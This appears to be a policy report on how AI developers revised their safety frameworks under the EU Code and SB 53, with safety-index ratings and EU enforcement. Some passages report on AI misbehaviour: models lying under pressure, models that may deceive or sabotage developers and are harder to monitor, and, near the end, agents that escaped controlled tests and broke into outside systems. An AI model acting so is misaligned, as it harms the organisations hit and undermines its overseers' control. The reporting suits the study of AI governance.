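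In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new approach. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but they often did not. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

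Anthropic also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of keeping its old structure and defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

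Anthropic replaced its old duties with new ones. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models could do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards it has. In some circumstances, outside experts will review these reports with little or no redaction. Anthropic will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grade itself against the goals in it, which it describes as "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

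Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Many readers had nevertheless believed that the company could not take back its promise to pause.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the revision with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred a company being honest about its constraints to one making promises it would not keep, and thought the new reports would make Anthropic more transparent. But it worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

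Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework in the SaferAI study, so the loss of its pause commitment weakened the best written practice in the industry on that point, although the framework became stronger on regular public reporting.

### Google DeepMind loosens some promises, then tightens others

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, ten weeks after the Code. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new danger threshold for harmful manipulation. They also announced that safety reviews would extend to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The Code's list of required risks may well have prompted the manipulation threshold, although Flynn, King and Dragan credited the company's own research.

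Flynn and colleagues also wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the danger thresholds. One definition had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new text dropped the number and replaced the years with "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind had promised to update each safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing, but now wrote only that it "may" do so. The announcement did not fully identify any of the 17 weakenings that Zhu counted.

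Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) became mostly stricter with version 3.1 in April. It introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, so that the company would assess some risks earlier. It also recommended stronger security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers for models that could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The company can still decide that a lower level of security is adequate.

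Several of these changes resemble requirements in the Code. Like version 3.1, the Code calls for protection against insiders and well-funded outsiders, and for a review of the framework at least once a year. In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher called the update a meaningful improvement and found it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations. The reviewer also noted that the framework still does not explain when outside experts will take part or who inside Google can block a release.

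### Meta adds 57 commitments

Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other in Zhu's study. Zhu also counted 13 strengthened commitments and 11 weakened ones. Meta had published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". The new framework adds loss of control to the cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks that the old one covered.

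One of the weakenings affected an important promise by Meta, its response to "high" risks. That response was "Do not release" under the old framework and is now "Deploy with mitigations", provided that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the old text also required Meta to reduce such risks to moderate. Meta disclosed the change in its changelog.

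The company had been less open in early 2025, when it replaced the file containing its first framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched the most capable existing models, but the replacement covered only those that exceeded them.

Meta has not signed the Code, so it had no signatory's duties to follow when it wrote the new framework. SB 53 may have influenced it, since Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists Meta among the five to eight companies the law covers. Meta also had a new model to defend, Muse Spark, and announced the framework alongside a safety report on it.

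### xAI revises without explanation

xAI published drafts in February 2025, a full framework that August, and revised versions on 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of the changes. By the June revision, SB 53 required large developers to publish a justification for material changes, and the Code required signatories to include a changelog with their updates. xAI may have given the AI Office an explanation that the public has not seen.

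The December version of xAI's framework came two days before SB 53 took effect and changed little. The June version weakened 24 commitments, including one of the few numerical limits in any framework. xAI had previously limited release to models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The June text instead refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security, and gives no number in that passage.

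The new wording closely follows the Code, so a reader who checked xAI's framework against the Code's headings might think it had improved, even though it had lost a limit that an outsider could test. But the old limit had not worked well. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week after publishing the limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model for programming. It later released another model that scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

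### One document for the law and one for everything else

Two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes how Anthropic assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of sabotage or loss of control. Anthropic said this would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary document describing what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

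OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements". This document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must give the AI Office under the Code. OpenAI (2026) still calls its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

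A company can have legitimate reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal filing. Its researchers may want to use different definitions of catastrophic or systemic risk from those in the laws, or cover models below the legal computing thresholds. A separate policy lets them try ideas without rewriting the filing each time. It also lets a regulator see exactly which promises the company accepts as binding.

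The drawback is that a company can leave its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that the law doesn't cover. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy.

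Zhu found a smaller example in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 contained plans for independent checks of the company's risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and regular tests by leading outside experts. Version 3.0 omits these commitments. The nearest passage in the compliance framework, which has legal force, covers much less. It states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

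OpenAI's legal document makes firmer commitments on some points than on others. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also estimates how likely and how severe most of the main risks are, which no company had promised to do when the Code came out. But it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, even though the Code usually requires independent testing. The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office might be more specific.

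The two kinds of document are still connected. OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions. In July 2026 Anthropic changed a threshold for automated AI research in its voluntary policy, and sixteen days later it made a matching change in the compliance framework, so a voluntary policy can still shape the binding one. Both companies have promised to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update to their legal documents, which matches the deadline in SB 53. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions of the compliance framework, but the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts by the time Zhu looked for them, so readers could not check the changes it reported.

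Google DeepMind has not published a separate compliance framework. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed this and thought the other two companies did not need to split theirs. Google's example shows that a company under both sets of rules can keep one framework and still add commitments to it.

### Do penalties reward vaguer promises?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose a company can write either "Outside experts will test every model for four weeks before release" or "We may involve outside experts where appropriate." It thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that it will cut the four weeks short to keep up with a competitor, and a 50 percent chance that the state would then prove a breach. The first promise therefore carries a 10 percent chance each year of a proven breach, while the second is so vague that the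 company could hardly break it.

With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the firm promise has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A proven breach could also bring legal fees and lost customers. If these came to another $50 million, the expected cost would rise to 0.2 × 0.5 × $51 million, or $5.1 million a year.

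Suppose the law also sets a standard for the promises. If there is a 30 percent chance that a regulator rejects the vague sentence as inadequate, and rejection costs the same total of $51 million, the expected cost of vagueness is $15.3 million a year.

| What the law punishes | Cost of the firm promise | Cost of the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promises, counting only the fine | $0.1 million | About zero |
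| Broken promises, counting lost business too | $5.1 million | About zero |
| Broken promises and inadequate ones | $5.1 million | $15.3 million |

SB 53 resembles the first two rows. The Code is closer to the last row, because it requires most outside tests even if a company's framework doesn't mention them. The incentive to be vague therefore depends less on whether the law has penalties than on what it requires a framework to contain. It also depends on how likely the company is to break its promise, since a company that is certain to allow the four weeks loses nothing by writing them down.

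The first public dispute under SB 53 was about wording of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied any violation. OpenAI argued that only a model that could also work independently for long periods needed the safeguards, but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous". It published its separate legal framework less than four months later. The timing fits the idea that companies move binding promises into more cautious documents, but OpenAI had other reasons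 to write one, including the approach of EU enforcement in August.

The size of the fine is a possible objection to the incentive argument. Gallagher argues both that SB 53 leads companies to minimise their commitments and that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company as large as OpenAI. But if the fine is too small to stop a company from breaking its promises, it is also too small to make the company rewrite them. Both claims can be true only if companies worry about other consequences of a breach, such as lawsuits or bad publicity. Companies that broke their promises already risked bad publicity before SB 53, so the law adds to that risk only through any extra attention an official finding would attract.

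The argument is also weaker because companies can easily revise their frameworks. A company that sees it may break its framework can change it first, as long as it publishes its reasons. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticised OpenAI for not doing this before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company can withdraw a firm promise at any time, it risks less by making one, and the public can rely on the promise less because the company may withdraw it just when it matters.

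Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 partly because developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It later argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their practices as competition intensified. This is a fair description of how SB 53 affects commitments in the frameworks it requires, since developers must now publicly justify dropping one, which nobody could demand before. The law doesn't protect promises in a voluntary policy this way.

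Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't want companies to write their own either. She prefers the model of US financial accounting, where an expert body writes the rules under a regulator's supervision. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes, took the simpler approach of requiring companies' safeguards to be reasonable. Either approach would add a penalty for vagueness, as in the last row of the table.

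### Law, competition or better knowledge

The law explains the form of many revisions. Anthropic and xAI published new documents within two weeks of SB 53's start date, Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations, and xAI and OpenAI now use the Code's terms. The law probably also explains some additions, such as Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation.

It explains the largest weakenings less well. Anthropic had already given California a different document when it dropped the pause, so it had little reason to fear a fine under SB 53 for breaking the voluntary one. OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed in April 2025, before the duties in either law applied. It could have been anticipating the Code, whose drafts were already public, but Zhu's evidence doesn't show this. OpenAI's later conduct doesn't suggest that it simply wanted weak rules, either.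 Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to go further than SB 53, a year after lobbying against the law. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors.

Competition is a better-supported explanation for why the promises to pause disappeared, and some of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown, though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, well before SB 53, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would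 discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 that outside reviewers found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta had not signed the Code and the other three had, so signing it can't be the common cause. All four compete for the same customers and researchers, but competition alone doesn't explain why Meta added 57 commitments or why Google DeepMind tightened its framework in April 2026.

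The remaining explanation is that companies learned their early promises were badly designed. They wrote many of these promises before anyone had tested models like today's, and Anthropic's account of its biology tests is specific enough to be credible. Learning would also explain why companies added so many commitments while removing others. But this explanation is convenient for companies, and it fits some cases poorly. For example, if experience had shown that a doubling of AI progress was the wrong threshold, Google DeepMind could have chosen another number.

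It is hard to tell whether Anthropic dropped the pause because of competition or because of what it learned, since part of what it learned was that pausing alone would put it at too great a competitive disadvantage. A law that made every leading developer pause under the same conditions would help to separate the two reasons. If competition was the main obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to accept the pause again. If the main obstacle was that nobody can tell when a model has crossed a danger threshold, the same dispute would return under the law, and regulators would have to settle it.

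## How expert ratings of developers have moved

Comparing versions of a company's framework shows what it has promised, but not how well it tests its models or limits what they can do. Since December 2024 the Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies on both promises and conduct. The reviewers for the second edition finished on 9 July 2025, the day before the Code came out, so their grades are a baseline for judging what has changed since.

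### How the reviewers grade

The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly for the strength of their models but also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, appears for the first time.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. Most of the evidence was public, including model cards, research papers and news reports. Staff also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The indicators fall into six domains:

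- **Risk assessment:** the tests a company has actually run on its main model.
- **Safety frameworks:** its written policy, judged on criteria that SaferAI developed.
- **Current harms:** results on public safety tests, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
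- **Information sharing:** disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

Seven reviewers, six of them academics and one the head of the advocacy group Encode, graded the domains they knew best. They used letters from A+ to F and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D.

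### Three editions compared

The table lists each company's position on the Code and its scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest edition.

| Company | Position on the Code | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
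| Google DeepMind | Signed | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No public position | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | – | – | 0.33 |

The list of companies grew with each edition, and a low-scoring newcomer widens the gap between the top and the rest even if no company's practice has changed. The next table therefore includes only the seven companies that appear in all three editions.

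| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top three | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of the other four | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Highest score | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Lowest score | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

With all nine companies included, the latest gap would be 1.56. In December 2025, the institute announced a "clear and growing divide" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), but the gap in overall scores had narrowed slightly.

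In July 2025 the institute blamed differences between companies on the lack of a "common regulatory floor". Over the following year the AI Act's duties began to apply and SB 53 took effect, but the highest score hardly moved and the lowest rose by only a tenth of a point. The average of the four weaker companies ended where it began, because a large fall at xAI offset gains at the other three.

Some of the movement between editions probably comes from the grading. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and then lost 0.55 within a year, without ever publishing a safety framework. The number of reviewers went from six to eight to seven, and only four people served on all three panels. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 37, and the two newest cover safety incidents and military use, which have little to do with the Code.

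If one of seven reviewers were replaced by someone who graded every company a full letter lower, every score would fall by about 0.14, which is more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind lost between the last two editions. The gaps between companies would stay the same, so comparisons within one edition are more reliable than trends over time.

The 2024 edition is even harder to compare because it covered only six companies and used yet another panel. Anthropic also came first that year, with a C, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*.

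### What the averages hide

The best grades fell in risk assessment, the domain closest to the conduct that the Code regulates. Anthropic and OpenAI each went from a B in winter 2025 to a C+ in summer 2026, while Google DeepMind stayed at C+. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic was the only company that had run trials with human participants to see whether its model helped them with dangerous biological work. A year later, no company had run such a trial on the model under review, so best practice clearly declined in this one respect.

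The reviewers also found that almost no company gets an independent check of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- after it dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer thought dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. A domain grade combines many provisions, so more reporting and outside review can outweigh the loss of the most demanding promise.

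Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score improved modestly, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below that. Meta did better in four domains, including safety frameworks, after its April rewrite. It did worse on current harms, where reviewers cited failures to protect children.

Part of the change in both companies' scores came from whether they answered the institute's survey. Answering counts as one of the indicators for information sharing, and the answers give reviewers more evidence. Meta answered in 2026 after ignoring both 2025 surveys, and its grade in that domain rose from D- to D+. xAI did not answer in 2026, the first time it had failed to do so, and its grade fell from C to D. These grade changes account for roughly 0.1 points of Meta's 0.22-point overall gain and 0.17 points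 of xAI's 0.52-point overall loss.

xAI also fell from D to F on governance. Its weaker framework of 30 June 2026 can't have contributed, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence four weeks earlier.

### Signatories and the rest

The four companies that signed the whole Code average 1.82 in the latest edition, and the four that signed none of it average 0.89. This gap is weak evidence that the Code improved scores, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already well ahead before the final Code existed. A company that already does most of what a code requires gives up little by signing it, so careful companies are more likely to sign.

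Comparing changes in scores instead of their levels partly avoids this problem. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the four signatories of the safety chapter with scores in both editions lost 0.03 points on average, while the three non-signatories gained 0.21. Excluding xAI turns the signatories' average loss into a gain of 0.15, so these figures don't support a conclusion about whether signing helps or does harm.

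The non-signatories are also a poor control group, because the AI Act and SB 53 bind Meta even though it refused to sign. If these laws had improved every company equally, comparing signatories with non-signatories would show no effect.

Another problem is that the evidence stops on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. A company that waited for these powers before improving would show no change in the summer grades. The next edition will be the first that could show such an improvement.

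The institute also counts signing the Code as an indicator, and in 2025 it recommended that Meta sign to improve its score. The direct effect is small, because signing is one of ten indicators in one of six domains and, with equal weights, could add at most about 0.07 to a company's score. Reviewers also saw relevant passages of the Code and of US state laws beside the evidence, as context rather than a marking scheme. They may therefore find it easier to give a good grade to a company that organises its documents around the Code.

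### What Mistral may have filed

Mistral is based in the EU and signed the whole Code, yet it came last. The institute calls this "European dissonance". It received an F in five domains. Its only higher grade was a D- for information sharing, where it got credit for signing the Code and the Seoul commitments. It still hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, and it didn't answer the survey. Its model did badly on public safety tests, and the reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

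Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and may publish little of them, so Mistral could have given officials a full framework that no reviewer saw. If it did, and if reviewers would have given it the same grades as Meta for risk assessment and safety frameworks, Mistral's overall score would rise by up to half a point, to about 0.8. That would be close to the scores of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai but still far below those of the leaders. A private document also couldn't improve Mistral's results on public tests.

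Mistral may also have had nothing to file. If it had no systemic-risk model in June 2026 and was not planning one, signing the Code committed it to very little, and its score is not evidence that the Code failed. If it had such a model and filed nothing, it was breaking its commitment.

This question became more pressing in October 2026, when Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, its largest and most capable model. It has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model of this size would therefore pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. If Mistral Large 4 did pass it, the AI Office should already have a report on the model. Euronews reported on 29 October that companies could download Mistral's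 latest model (*Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026), and a developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

The same lack of public evidence affects the other signatories. The institute acknowledges it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It can't assess how well companies protect their model parameters from theft, because they rarely publish that information. Some of the Code's most specific requirements concern security, so companies could greatly improve their security without their grades changing.

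### Reviewers with high standards and a sponsor with a cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, responded to the summer 2025 results by calling legally binding safety standards "the only solution", and in February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for such rules in the United States. It describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Low grades help the institute's case for regulation, and it chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence.

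Some indicators reward companies for agreeing with the institute. A company gains credit for signing the Code, supporting AI safety laws, and endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. A company could manage its risks well and still lose marks for opposing a particular bill.

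The reviewers also apply very strict standards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has served on every panel, wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirement for nuclear reactors. No company would meet that standard. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which publicly criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

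High standards explain why no company has scored above C+, but not how the companies rank. A bias in favour of regulation should help companies that accept the EU's rules, yet the panel ranked one of them last and raised the score of the most prominent company to refuse them. SaferAI's study of frameworks also placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this only partly confirms the ranking because the institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria for one of its six domains.

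### A separate measure of openness

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere rate how much companies disclose about their models, from the training data to what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The latest edition of the ratings, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, was published in December 2025.

Part of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index itself. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which makes images. In the 13 scores listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the four new companies average 21.5 and the other nine average 49, so adding the new companies accounts for about half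 of the fall.

| Company | Position on the Code | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Signed | 95 |
| Writer | Signed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Not signed | 66 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 46 |
| Google | Signed | 41 |
| Amazon | Signed | 39 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 32 |
| Meta | Refused | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | 26 |
| Mistral | Signed | 18 |
| Midjourney | Not signed | 14 |
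| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 14 |

Stanford HAI observes that signatories tend to score better. The seven companies that signed the whole Code average 49, against 34 for the five that signed nothing. But most of that difference comes from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, and without them the signatories average 36. The companies had also released all the assessed models before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began to apply to new models. The scores therefore describe the industry before regulation, and a later edition could use them as a baseline.

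Mistral also ranks near the bottom on a transparency measure from researchers unconnected to the Future of Life Institute's panel. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Mistral was one of six companies that did not submit their own transparency report, so the researchers compiled one for each from what they could find. Those six companies average 25, while the seven that submitted reports average 54. Companies that cooperate with raters may be more open to begin with, but their cooperation also helps raters find things to give credit for.

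The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public ratings can raise the minimum without doing much to improve best practice. Stanford University (2025) adds that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. A legal duty to disclose would be such an incentive.

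### What companies say about regulation

For a survey in Stanford HAI's report, the report's team and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in many industries and regions, though not in China, which rules affected their decisions about responsible AI.

| Influence on decisions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
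| None of the listed rules | 17% | 12% |

The share of companies with no responsible AI policy also fell, from 24 to 11 percent. Regulation may have contributed, but so may customers, insurers or bad experiences with AI. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so few would have duties under the Code's safety chapter.

A company's statement that a law influenced its decision is also weak evidence of what it did. A company that removed a promise because its lawyers advised it to could truthfully say that the AI Act had influenced it. Some answers may reflect little more than familiarity with a rule's name. The share of respondents citing a US executive order rose in 2025, although the Biden-era order had been revoked early that year. Some of them may have meant a newer order.

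Companies also rated how fully they had put responsible AI practices in place, on a scale from 1 to 4. The European average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Asia-Pacific companies improved by the same amount, from 2.2 to 2.5, and Latin American companies by slightly more, from 1.8 to 2.2. If the AI Act were the main cause, European companies should have improved most, unless companies elsewhere were also preparing for it because they sell in Europe.

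## What regulators and developers have done since the rules took effect

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models. The latest AI Safety Index came too early to show how developers responded. Since August, the Commission has questioned dozens of companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the highest grades in the Index, have let outside assessors into their companies on terms that go beyond the Code.

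### From a question to a fine

The Commission prefers to start with a conversation. In the year before its powers began, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and the European Commission still calls these its first tool of choice. If a dialogue doesn't settle the matter, the office can go further:

1. It can formally request information. If a company doesn't answer, the office can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
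2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can open proceedings that may end in a fine. The company sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply.

The steps need not come in this order. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to investigate before opening proceedings. In urgent cases where a model threatens serious harm, the Commission can also provisionally keep the model off the market.

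When it evaluates a model, the Commission may demand the source code, the model's parameters and access to the servers that host it. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, since a developer that could watch the tests might prepare the model for them.

Losing the EU market would hurt most companies more than a fine. For a developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, the maximum fine of 3 percent would cost €600 million, while a year without EU sales would cost €4 billion in revenue. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a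 recall in connection with specific incidents before.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure, 40, for everyone at the office who worked on AI safety in June. If the strictest duties apply to 5 to 15 developers, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has about two to seven people per developer.

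### The first requests

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the office "very cooperative" until then.

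Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The requests also required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored its informal enquiries.

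Virkkunen did not name the companies that got the safety questions. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. A request may therefore mean only that the office knew less about a company, and is not a sign that the company manages risk badly.

During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got out of controlled tests and into outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about these incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

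The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to do so that month or in January, but as of 6 December it had not. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

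### Does the Act cover internal testing?

An investigation would have to address Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Because the agents escaped during tests, some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply.

The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This position is hard to reconcile with a broad exemption for testing, but it fits the purpose of the duties, because a company can't assess whether a model might escape human control if the company waits until the day of release to start.

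Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. A model that hasn't been placed on the market doesn't fit that structure well, even if it has broken into a real company's servers.

The answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale, because the exemption covers work before release. Stan names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of two that attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU at the time, the Commission has a stronger case than it would with an unreleased prototype.

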